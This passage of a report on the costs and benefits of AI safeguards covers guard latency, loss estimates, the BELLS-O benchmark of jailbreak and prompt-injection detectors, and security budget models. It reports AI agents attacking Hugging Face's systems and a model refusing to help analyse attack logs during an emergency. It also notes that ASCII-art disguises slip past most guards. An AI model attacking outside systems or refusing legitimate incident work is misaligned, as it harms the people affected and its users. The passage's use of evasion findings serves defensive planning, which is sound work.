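Uber then made the guard faster by tuning the serving software. The guard writes only one token, "allow" or "block", so it spends nearly all its time reading. About 93% of what it reads is the same instructions every time, so the server stores its work on them and reuses it. In later tests on a single chip, 90% of calls finished within 57–61 milliseconds, not counting the network. The slowest 1% still took longer than 100 milliseconds once traffic reached 30 requests a second. The same changes might have brought the rejected model under the limit too, so it makes sense to try tuning before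 rejecting a more accurate model for being slow.

### When a slow check is worth the wait

Reasoning is most useful when the rules are new or complicated. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), models labelled content under several written policies at once, and a case counted as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner got 52.2% of cases right, the open model gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3%, and the general-purpose model it was trained from got 32.5%. All of these models reason, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of reasoning. Unlike ordinary classifiers, though, they don't need retraining when the policy changes.

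Na likewise expects reasoning to help when a policy has several steps or the guard must look something up. A company can also show written reasoning to an auditor or to a customer who appeals a decision, though a developer could wait to generate it until someone asks.

The Safety Reasoner is too slow to run on everything, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what it checks. This arrangement can easily fit a latency budget. Suppose 5.5% of requests, the share that Anthropic's cascade passes on, go to a ten-second check. The average added delay is 0.55 seconds, but about 94 in 100 requests have no extra wait and the rest wait ten seconds. The product would still meet a latency target like Uber's, which covers only 90% of calls.

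The developer should therefore also look at the slowest 1% of calls and who is making them, because a chemistry student or a security researcher may trigger the slow check several times a day, while most customers never trigger it.

Delay also matters less when the task is long. A ten-second check would triple or quadruple the time a short chat answer takes, but would add only about 0.1% to a two-hour coding task. Developers of agents can therefore use checks at the start of a long task, or before a risky step, that would be too slow for a chatbot.

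### How users respond to delay

Google reported in 2009 that when it slowed its search results by 100–400 milliseconds, people made 0.2–0.6% fewer searches. If a slow safeguard reduced a chatbot's $20 million yearly revenue by 0.6%, the company would lose $120,000. That is more than the $83,000 of compute that Anthropic's final cascade would add to a $10 million inference bill. Chatbot users already wait seconds for answers, so they may well be less sensitive to a few hundred extra milliseconds than people searching the web.

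The public evidence for AI products comes mostly from OpenAI and concerns waits of seconds or minutes. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safeguard that moved sensitive and emotional ChatGPT conversations to slower reasoning models, according to a statement by Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT (reproduced in Willison, 2025). On October 3 it moved conversations showing acute distress back to the fast model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that an update had made the fast model just as good at handling them, and that users would get help more quickly. OpenAI therefore used the slower safeguard for these conversations only until training could replace it, by its own account without reducing users' protection.

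OpenAI's next change is better evidence that delay drives users away. ChatGPT had also been automatically sending difficult questions to reasoning models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that the company stopped this on December 11 for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. Automatic routing had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7%. According to an unnamed source cited by The Decoder, it had also reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because those models could take minutes to answer.

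Reasoning models also cost more to run, so delay may not have been the only reason, or even the main one. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying that users preferred faster responses. This suggests that even people who use a model meant to be slow have limited patience. But users accept a wait they have asked for, and OpenAI later gave free users a "Think" button for harder questions.

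A developer can't tell from any of this how many customers it would lose for each extra second of delay. The reliable way to find out is to add the delay, without the safeguard's refusals, for a random group of users for a few weeks and compare their retention with that of other users. The developer can then convert the loss to dollars and include it in the budget alongside compute and false refusals.

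### What is lost when a check runs afterwards

If users won't wait for a check, the developer can run it asynchronously, sending the answer without waiting for the result. OpenAI sometimes does this with its Safety Reasoner, and can still step in if the check finds something unsafe. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, two cloud services that host AI models, have offered customers a setting that streams text while the content filter is still checking it.

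Yu and colleagues point out that a product cannot withdraw text it has already shown. The amount of text shown while a check runs is roughly the writing speed multiplied by the time the check takes. At 50 tokens a second, a 36-millisecond check lets about two more tokens through. A ten-second check would let through 500, three times the length of the whole answer in the example above.

In chat, a late alarm is still useful. The provider can close the account before the next request, and someone planning serious harm often needs many answers and then has to act on them. A late alarm helps less if the harm is done as soon as the user reads the answer, as with encouragement to someone considering suicide.

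An agent may itself do damage before anyone reads its output. If it acts every two seconds, it can take five more actions during a ten-second check, and 900 in the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for raising an alert in its research monitoring. By then it may have sent a payment or deleted a database, and closing the account won't reverse either.

Even a check that holds back the agent's reply can come too late to prevent harm. Uber's guard screens the user's request and the final reply, but not the tool calls in between, so an agent could transfer money before the guard screens the message confirming it. Pal and colleagues plan to check tool calls before they run.

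Checking every tool call with a slow guard would take too long, but the developer can reserve it for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in a task, and three of them send money or delete files. A ten-second check before every call would add 33 minutes. Checking only those three would add 30 seconds, and running a 68-millisecond guard before each of the other 197 would add about 13 more.

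## Estimating losses and how far a safeguard reduces them

To decide whether any of these checks is worth its cost, a developer has to estimate its expected loss from incidents and the share of that loss the safeguard would prevent. The yearly benefit of a safeguard therefore depends on three numbers:

benefit = chance of an incident × average loss × share prevented

If an incident has a 5% chance of happening this year and would cost $1 million, a filter that prevents 60% of such incidents is worth up to $30,000 a year.

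### The parts of a loss

| Part of the loss | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Investigation and repair | Staff time, compute and outside experts |
| Lost customers | Number who leave × the profit each would have brought |
| Legal costs | Lawyers' fees, plus likely settlements × the chance of paying them |
| Fines | The likely fine, not the legal maximum × the chance of a fine |
| Reputation | Customers, staff and investors who stay away |
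| Withdrawn products | Daily profit × days off the market |

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how few of these costs outsiders can see. OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company had spent 3 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on the investigation, partly on having AI agents read more than 7 billion logs. For *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) asked three AI infrastructure experts what that compute was worth. They estimated $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and Forlini considered about $7 million a safe estimate. OpenAI may have diverted the chips from research, in which case it lost research rather than paying an extra bill.

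That estimate covers only compute up to early August. It leaves out the two-week training pause, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold on August 18, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It is hard to say how much of this delay to attribute to the incident, because OpenAI said its new controls were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, and it had also just rated Astra "Critical".

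The break-in may lead to other costs later. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help its users build cyber defences. That is about 14 times the most likely cost of the investigation. In September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. If a loss of investor trust lowered the price of a $100 billion company by 1%, its owners would lose $1 billion, far more than any estimate of the compute cost.

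Early accounts of an incident can also understate its scale. People first believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. The research institute METR later found that roughly 700 had done so over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Legal costs are often secret. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose app lets users chat with fictional characters, agreed to settle lawsuits from families whose children had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm. They did not disclose the terms (Fortune, 2026). Character.AI also gave up part of its product when it stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

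The public figure for a fine is usually the maximum. In January 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, was investigating X over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok. The law firm Crowell & Moring put the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of global revenue. A company with £500 million in revenue could therefore be fined up to £50 million. If it has a 4% chance of being fined, and would expect to pay a tenth of the maximum if it were, its expected loss is £200,000.

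The loss from withdrawing a product is easier to estimate. US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer whose product earns $50 million a year in profit would lose about $2.5 million in that time, not counting later profit from customers who switched to a rival and stayed.

### Surveys and share prices

A company that has never had an incident often starts its loss estimate from a survey. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, up from $4.44 million in the 2025 report. The newer figure comes from 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

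Every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the survey measures the cost of a breach but not the chance of having one. Organisations that agree to discuss their breaches may also differ from those that refuse. IBM, which sells security products, recommends controls to buy on the same page that announces the average. It also reports there that companies making extensive use of AI and automation in security saved $1.93 million per breach compared with those using none. Those companies may also have had better staff or simpler systems, so the tools alone may not save that much. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says security teams "quietly use" the survey "to justify next year's budget".

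The survey's AI figures are easy to misuse. IBM's press release (2026) gives an average of $6 million for "AI-enabled" breaches, but these are mostly attacks in which criminals used deepfakes or AI-written malware. The average is little help in estimating what a company loses when its own chatbot gives dangerous advice. A deployer can use the survey as a rough guide to the cost of stolen data but needs other evidence for other kinds of harm.

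Share prices offer a broader measure of losses, since investors try to account for all future costs. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 reports of serious cyber incidents that US companies filed with the securities regulator. Prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%.

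The difference between small and large companies may come partly from how Block measured size. He used each company's market value when he collected the data, not before the incident, so a company whose shares had collapsed was more likely to count as small. He also didn't subtract overall market movements.

The evidence on AI incidents is thinner. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average short-term loss in share value of 21.04%, relative to the return expected without the incident. But its sample was only five US firms, so one firm with other bad news could account for much of the result. For a company worth $10 billion, a 3% fall is $300 million and a 21% fall is $2.1 billion, so these studies can't give a large developer a usable figure. A developer that uses a share-price estimate should not add repair bills and lawsuits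 to it, because the fall in price already includes what investors expect those to cost.

### Why a few large losses matter so much

An average can depend mostly on losses that hardly ever happen. In this invented example, most incidents are cheap.

| Loss | Share of incidents | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 70% | $70,000 |
| $1 million | 25% | $250,000 |
| $10 million | 4.5% | $450,000 |
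| $200 million | 0.5% | $1,000,000 |
| **Average** | | **$1,770,000** |

The typical incident costs $100,000, but the average is nearly $1.8 million, and more than half of that average comes from the one incident in 200 that costs $200 million. A company with records of 100 incidents would have a 61% chance of having no $200 million loss among them. It would then probably estimate the average at about $800,000, less than half the true figure.

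*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. If IBM's sample had included one more organisation with a loss that large, the average would have risen from $4.99 million to about $6.06 million. Even a carefully calculated average is not enough for catastrophic losses, so a developer should estimate its worst plausible losses separately, using lawsuits and fines in its industry instead of relying on its own records.

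### Counting incidents that nobody reported

The chance of an incident is harder to estimate than its cost, because many incidents never become public. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, which rely on media coverage. They could compare 1,901 of these with the securities filings of the companies involved, and the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). Journalists had found the others, so 1.7% is not the share of incidents that become public. That share is unknown, because nobody knows how many incidents neither companies nor journalists reported.

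Suppose that 2 of 100 similar companies had an incident reported in the news last year. The reported rate is 2%, but if the news covers only one incident in five, the true rate is 10%. The unreported incidents are probably smaller, so a developer that raises its estimate of the chance of an incident should also lower its estimate of the average loss per incident.

Companies can also miss their own incidents. Forlini reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records and found three unrelated cases of its AI doing the same kind of thing. A developer that has recorded no incidents should first check how thoroughly it has searched.

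### What BELLS-O found about price and performance

The remaining estimate is how much of the loss a safeguard prevents, and test scores are the usual starting point. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran the same tests on 33 supervision systems from 17 developers. Some were specialised guards, and others were general-purpose models asked to judge whether a text was harmful.

The researchers tested ordinary moderation on 1,400 prompts, 300 of them harmless, and 1,300 prompt-answer pairs. For jailbreaks, they used about 19,000 prompts, including requests disguised with 13 techniques such as role play and coded text. They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will process. They measured detection, false alarms, delay and cost for each system.

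| Task | System | Harm caught | False alarms | Delay | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.09 |
| Harmful answers | GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.95 |
| Harmful answers | Mistral Large 3 | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.85 s | $1.36 |
| Harmful answers | Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.01 |
| Jailbreaks | Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.6% | 14.1% | 0.66 s | $0.10 |
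| Jailbreaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 2.03 s | $1.25 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s | $0.14 |

More expensive models often performed no better. For checking answers, GPT-5.2 cost about 11 times as much as Qwen3Guard, a specialised guard, and caught no more harm. On jailbreaks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 13 times as much as Grok 4.1 Fast, caught less and raised about as many false alarms. Specialised guards did worse on jailbreaks because they tended to react to the disguise instead of the request behind it. Lakera Guard caught the most, but it also flagged four-fifths of the harmless requests written in the same style.

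Larger and newer models from the same developer rarely caught more jailbreaks, but they usually flagged fewer harmless requests. Ministral 14B cost twice as much as Ministral 3B and caught slightly fewer jailbreaks, but it flagged 9.7% of harmless requests, compared with 29.3% for the smaller model.

The system that is cheapest to run can cost the most overall once false alarms are included. Ministral 3B would save about 7 cents per 1,000 answers compared with Qwen3Guard. But at the false-alarm rate in its test, it would also block 69 harmless answers, which would cost $188 at the $2.73 per refusal used earlier.

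A guard that flagged none of BELLS-O's 300 harmless examples could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%, or 13 per 1,000. For comparison, Anthropic's cascade refused about 0.5 queries per 1,000 in production. BELLS-O can help a developer rule out bad guards, but the developer needs thousands of its own harmless conversations to estimate how often the remaining ones would raise false alarms.

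### From test scores to protection

A vendor's own scores need more caution. Waibl and colleagues point out that the AI Guardrails Index, an earlier comparison of 24 systems, comes from a company whose own products rank first in most of its categories. Scores can also be too high by accident. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful prompts, partly because another Mistral model had written some of them. After the researchers had a different model reword those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%.

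The larger problem with benchmarks is that they leave out attackers who rewrite a failed attack and try again. If a guard catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95^20). Real attempts are not independent. The same wording may fail every time, and the provider may close the account, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. Red-teaming, such as the hundreds of thousands of attempts on Anthropic's classifiers, therefore gives better evidence of protection than a fixed test.

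An attacker can also choose the method that works best. In BELLS-O, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the harmful requests disguised as ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). The other two caught more but also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art. A system's average score is therefore a poor predictor of how well it would stop an attacker who knows to use ASCII art.

BELLS-O did not test long conversations, agents or real traffic, where a guard may also receive inputs its developers didn't plan for. Tom's Hardware reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack on its systems, Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands. The company had to switch to a Chinese model during the emergency.

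A safeguard also can't catch what it doesn't check. OpenAI's technical report says that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and that the company detected suspicious activity on July 19. OpenAI later said that it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work, according to Forlini. A developer can allow for this by multiplying three shares:

share prevented = share of activity checked × share of harm caught × share stopped in time

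If a monitor covers half of a company's activity, catches 95% of the incidents there, and raises the alarm in time in 80% of those cases, it prevents only 38% of all incidents.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers can't add up the protection from several safeguards, because more than one may stop the same attack. If two safeguards each stop 60% of attacks and fail independently, 40% of attacks get past the first and 40% of those get past the second, so 16% get past both. But safeguards often miss the same attacks, and then the second adds much less.

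The ASCII art result shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 5% of attacks use ASCII art, and that a company runs two guards that each catch 10% of those attacks and 95% of all others. Each guard alone misses 9.25% of attacks. If the guards fail independently within each type of attack, the pair misses 81% of the ASCII art attacks and 0.25% of the others, or 4.3% of all attacks. That is about five times the 0.9% (0.0925 × 0.0925) that the pair would miss if their failures were independent across all attacks. If every attacker switched to ASCII art, 81% of attacks would get through.

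A developer can measure how much a second guard adds by running it on the attacks that the first one missed. If it catches only 20% of them, it will prevent only 20% of the remaining losses, even if it scored 95% on the full test. A weaker guard could be a better purchase if it fails on different attacks from the first.

### Working with ranges

None of these estimates will be precise, so a developer should give each one a low, middle and high value. Suppose a company puts the chance of an incident at 3–10% a year (middle value 6%). It puts the average loss at $0.8–1.8 million (middle value $1.2 million), depending largely on how it treats the rare $200 million loss above. It expects a safeguard to prevent 40–80% of incidents (middle value 60%). The middle values give a yearly benefit of $43,200. The table shows what happens when one estimate changes and the others stay at their middle values.

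| Estimate that changes | Range | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident | 3–10% | $21,600–72,000 |
| Average loss | $0.8–1.8 million | $28,800–64,800 |
| Share prevented | 40–80% | $28,800–57,600 |
| All three together | All low to all high | $9,600–144,000 |

These estimates are enough to justify buying the safeguard if it costs $5,000 a year and rejecting it if it costs $200,000. At $50,000, the decision depends on which values are right. The company could draw thousands of random combinations from the three ranges to see how often the safeguard pays for itself and what its average benefit is. It should then try to narrow the estimate that matters most, which here is the chance of an incident. Searching old logs for unnoticed incidents would probably help more than running another benchmark.

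## The Gordon–Loeb model of how much to spend

A developer can decide whether to buy one safeguard by estimating what it prevents. Setting a whole budget is harder because the developer can stop at any level of spending. The Gordon–Loeb model for finding the best level comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). Gordon and Loeb wrote about companies protecting information such as customer lists, but noted that the model could also apply to other assets.

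### The model

The model has four quantities. L is the loss if an incident happens, v is the chance of an incident with no spending, z is the amount spent, and S(z, v) is the chance that remains after spending z. (Gordon and Loeb separate the chance of an attack from the chance that it succeeds, and fold the first into L. A developer that has estimated the yearly chance of an incident directly can use it as v.)

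Spending z lowers the expected loss from vL to S(z, v)L. The developer chooses z to make the net benefit as large as possible:

(v − S(z, v))L − z

This gives the same answer as minimising the sum of spending and remaining expected loss. Because L is the developer's own loss, the answer is the private optimum. Counting harm to outsiders would require a larger L.

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about the breach function S. First, a system with no risk stays that way whatever the company spends. Second, if the company spends nothing, the chance of an incident stays at v. Third, each extra dollar lowers the chance by less than the dollar before, and enough spending can bring it as close to zero as the company likes without reaching zero.

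The rule of spending until the next dollar no longer prevents a dollar of loss gives an equation for the best budget, z∗:

−S′(z∗, v) × L = 1

S′ is the slope of the breach function, the change in breach probability per extra dollar. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the best budget is zero.

To get numbers out of the model, a developer needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb studied two classes:

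Class I: S = v / (αz + 1)^β

Class II: S = v^(αz + 1)

In both classes, each dollar buys more protection when α is larger. A larger β has the same effect in Class I, where β must be at least 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has a 64% chance of losing $400,000, and its safeguards follow the Class I curve with α = 0.00001 and β = 1. Gordon and Loeb use the same loss, α and β in their illustrations. On this curve, spending $100,000 halves the risk, spending $200,000 cuts it to a third of its original level, and spending $300,000 cuts it to a quarter.

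| Spending | Chance of an incident | Expected loss left | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 64% | $256,000 | $256,000 |
| $40,000 | 45.7% | $182,900 | $222,900 |
| $60,000 | 40% | $160,000 | **$220,000** |
| $80,000 | 35.6% | $142,200 | $222,200 |
| $100,000 | 32% | $128,000 | $228,000 |

The best budget is $60,000, or 23.4% of the $256,000 expected loss. The company would still have a 40% chance of an incident, which may look negligent, but lowering it to 32% would cost another $40,000 and reduce expected losses by only $32,000. Spending $20,000 too much or too little raises the combined total of spending and expected losses by less than $3,000, so a rough estimate of the curve may be good enough.

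When β = 1, Gordon and Loeb's formula for the optimum reduces to

z∗ = √(H × vL) − H

where H = 1/α is the cost of halving the risk. Here the square root of $100,000 × $256,000 is $160,000, and subtracting $100,000 leaves $60,000. Engineers who have no idea what α is can probably make a reasonable guess at H.

The formula gives zero or less when halving the risk would cost at least as much as the expected loss. With a 64% chance of an incident and an H of $100,000, the company should spend nothing if the potential loss is $156,250 or less. At $156,250, the first dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, and each later dollar reduces it by less.

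Above that point, the best budget grows more slowly than the loss. Increasing the potential loss 25-fold, from $400,000 to $10 million, would increase the best budget less than 12-fold, to $700,000, which is only 11% of the expected loss.

### Why the riskiest product may not deserve the most money

Gordon and Loeb found that the product most likely to have an incident may not warrant the most spending, depending on the curve relating spending to risk. The table varies only the starting risk, with the loss still at $400,000 and α unchanged.

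| Chance of an incident with no spending | Expected loss | Best budget, Class I | Best budget, Class II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80,000 | $0 | $15,700 |
| 40% | $160,000 | $26,500 | $41,800 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $41,400 | $47,100 |
| 60% | $240,000 | $54,900 | $39,900 |
| 70% | $280,000 | $67,300 | $0 |
| 90% | $360,000 | $89,700 | $0 |

On the Class II curve, spending $100,000 squares the probability of a loss. That reduces a 50% risk to 25% and prevents $100,000 of expected losses, but it reduces a 90% risk only to 81% and prevents $36,000. Gordon and Loeb's example of a risk too high to be worth reducing is a company trying to keep secret its plan to sell a business unit, when many people could leak the news. A chatbot open to millions of anonymous users may be similar if the harm is one offensive answer on social media, because someone will almost certainly get such an answer and a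 somewhat better filter hardly changes that.

A highly vulnerable system can also warrant less spending because it is easy to fix. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives the example of a company that has 20 sets of data and spends on protecting each in steps of $1 million. It assumes that protection works best where the risk is highest. For data worth $100 million, the company spends $4 million if the starting risk is 60% but only $3 million if it is 80%. In the 80% case, the first $3 million cuts the risk to 1.25%, so a fourth million would prevent only about $0.6 million of expected losses.

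Oddly, in that example, the data that started at 80% risk ends up safer after the same $3 million than the data that started at 20%, which still has a 5% risk. Willemson argues in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that the model needs an extra condition on how the remaining risk depends on the starting risk. A natural version would require the more vulnerable system to remain more vulnerable after equal spending. That seems right for two similar products, but a product with one serious flaw can easily become safer than a product with dozens of small ones.

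A developer should rank products by how much loss the next dollar spent on safeguards would prevent. A high starting risk is a reason to look at a product first, but the developer still needs to find out whether spending would reduce that risk.

### Why the best budget is at most 37% of expected loss

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both of their classes, the best budget is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. They left open whether this limit held for every curve that met their assumptions.

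Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved the 1/e rule for all breach functions that are log-convex, meaning that the logarithm of the breach probability S is a convex function of spending. Under such a function, each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, independently proved the same result.

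The proof takes a few lines. Let S∗ be the chance of an incident at the best budget z∗. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so at zero spending, where S = v, the curve ln S is at least as high as the tangent drawn at z∗:

ln v ≥ ln S∗ + z∗ × (−S′ / S∗)

At the best budget, −S′ = 1/L. Substituting this and rearranging gives

z∗ ≤ S∗L × ln(v / S∗)

Now let u = S∗/v, the share of the original risk that remains. The right-hand side becomes vL × u × ln(1/u). The part that depends on u is zero when all the risk remains (u = 1), falls towards zero again when almost none does, and is largest at u = 1/e, where it equals 1/e. Therefore

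z∗ ≤ vL/e ≈ 0.37 × vL

The 37% result is an upper limit, and most developers should spend less. For Class I with β = 1, the best budget never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. The best budget reaches 37% only if every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk and the first dollar prevents $2.72 of losses.

| Loss prevented by the first dollar, on that curve | Best budget as a share of expected loss |
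|---|---|
| $1 or less | 0% |
| $2 | 35% |
| $2.72 | 37% |
| $10 | 23% |
| $100 | 5% |

The best budget is small when safeguards work badly, because they aren't worth buying. It is also small when they work very well, because a little money removes nearly all the risk. A developer that treats 37% of its expected loss as a target will overspend in both cases. The company in the first section had a 10% chance of losing $2 million, and its best budget was $40,000, or 20% of its expected loss. Spending the full 37%, about $74,000, would have left it roughly $13,000 worse off.

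The ceiling is most useful for rejecting budgets. A vendor who proposes a $150,000 monitoring system to a company whose expected loss is $200,000 needs to explain why this case is an exception.

### When the best budget is above 37%

There are real exceptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, answered Gordon and Loeb's open question by constructing curves that meet all their assumptions and still justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. They start from the formula

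S = v(1 − z/b)^k

which reaches zero when the company has spent b. Willemson then adjusts the far end of the curve so that the risk never quite disappears. These curves aren't log-convex, because each dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk as spending approaches b. With k = 2, for example, the first quarter of b removes 44% of the risk, and the third quarter removes 75% of what is left by then.

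The 50% limit applies because Gordon and Loeb required a smooth curve with a continuous second derivative, which forces k above 2. Willemson saw no economic reason for that requirement. Without it, k can be close to 1, and the best budget can approach 100% of the expected loss.

For an example with k near 1, suppose a training dataset contains thousands of private records, each of which adds $1 of expected loss and costs 90 cents to remove. Every record is equally worth removing, so the company should remove them all, spending 90% of the expected loss.

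Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, had already changed the assumptions more drastically, and the rule failed. In one of his curves, returns rise at first and fall later. Returns on many AI safeguards probably also rise at first, since a classifier trained on twenty examples is nearly useless. In this invented case, an incident would cost $2 million.

| Spending | Chance of an incident | Spending plus expected loss |
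|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $200,000 |
| $50,000 | 9.5% | $240,000 |
| $100,000 | 4% | **$180,000** |
| $150,000 | 3% | $210,000 |

The best budget is half the expected loss. A developer that spent the first $50,000, saw little improvement and stopped would have chosen the worst row in the table. On a curve like this, the rule of spending until the next dollar reduces expected loss by less than a dollar can fail, so the developer has to compare the overall results of different budgets.

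Fixed costs cause a similar problem. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company already has some security staff and systems, so it can buy more protection in small amounts. Suppose the company in the worked example had to spend $35,000 on a sandbox before any other spending had any effect. Its best total budget would rise to $95,000, just over 37% of the expected loss. If the sandbox cost more than $36,000, the programme would cost more than it saved, and the best budget would be zero.

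Lelarge's condition helps a developer judge which case applies. He shows that the curve is log-convex when a company can choose among independent protections, each of which removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, and buys the best value first. He lets the company buy part of a protection, which smooths out the steps. Safeguards that miss the same attacks are not independent, but this overlap usually makes the later ones weaker and so keeps the budget below the ceiling. The ceiling is more likely to fail when safeguards depend on each other, as when a monitor's alarms are useful only if someone is hired to read them.

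### When attackers respond

In the original model, the chance of an attack stays the same whatever the company does. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, add an attacker who sees how well protected the system is and then decides how many times to try. Each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability s, and a success is worth G. After y attempts, the chance of a breach is

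1 − (1 − s)^y

The attacker gives up completely once s is no higher than 1 − e^(−c/G). Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reducing s to that level the "Price of Deterrence". In one of their examples, an attempt costs $10,000 and a breach is worth $100,000 to the attacker, so the defender has to reduce s to 9.5%.

The defender would also lose $100,000 from a breach, and its safeguards follow the Class II curve with α = 0.0001. The table shows the budgets from the two models' formulas.

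| Chance that one attempt succeeds, with no spending | Gordon–Loeb budget | Budget when the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $10,700 | $9,500 |
| 60% | $21,900 | $36,000 |
| 79% | $26,400 | $89,800 |
| 85% | $19,900 | $0 |

The budgets are nearly equal at 30%, but at 79% the defender should spend more than three times the one-sided model's budget. Part of the increase is because the attacker can try repeatedly. With a 60% chance per attempt and no spending, the attacker would eventually get in 89% of the time, so the true expected loss is $89,000, not $60,000. But the best budget is still 40% of that larger figure.

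The defender also faces a nearly all-or-nothing choice. A little protection helps less than the one-sided model predicts, because the attacker may respond by trying harder. The defender therefore pays for full deterrence unless it would cost more than the breaches. In that case, the defender in this example spends nothing.

This makes the model unreliable for setting an exact budget, since a small change in an estimate can move the answer from $90,000 to zero. The model also assumes a single attacker who knows s and cares only about money. Developers can't estimate how much someone gains from breaking chatbots for fun, and such a person may enjoy a harder target more. The warning about the one-sided budget is still sound for products that attract paid criminals.

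Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, built a version for AI systems. The developer can pay to find flaws before attackers do, or to repair them faster after an attack. The attacker gives up when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ attacker's gain per day × attacker's search rate / cost of search

In the last two terms, search rate and cost are both per unit of effort. Suppose a working jailbreak earns an attacker $1,000 a day, and each $5,000 of effort adds 0.1 a day to the rate of finding one. The right-hand side is 1,000 × 0.1 / 5,000 = 0.02. A developer that would take ten days on average to find the flaw (a rate of 0.1) and five to repair it (a rate of 0.2) just deters the attacker. If both steps took twice as long, the attacker would find the flaw before the developer half the time.

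The developer could also keep finding flaws at the slower speed and repair them in two and a half days. Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out that option because spending in the model reduces only the chance of an incident, not how long it lasts. Majumdar and Chavan also find that deterrence isn't always worth its price. When finding flaws is expensive, the cheapest choice is to accept some successful attacks.

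Gordon himself (2025, in *Risk Matters*) argues that AI has made this contest between attackers and defenders faster and more complex, but he still recommends the original model as a framework for setting budgets.

### How well the model fits AI safeguards

The model's central assumption, diminishing returns, fits AI safeguards fairly well. Majumdar and Chavan show why this happens in testing. If each round of red-teaming and repair has at least a 20% chance of finding and fixing a given flaw, the flaw has at most a 33% chance of surviving five rounds and an 11% chance of surviving ten. At 20%, the first five rounds remove about 67 percentage points of risk and the next five about 22, because each round removes the same percentage of what is left. A budget can reach the 37% ceiling on this kind of curve.

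Gordon and Loeb's result requires that repairs last, but further training can undo them. Longer conversations and new tools also make new attacks possible, so some risk may remain however much a developer spends. Gordon and Loeb checked a version of Class I in which spending can't remove part of the risk, and their ceiling on spending still held.

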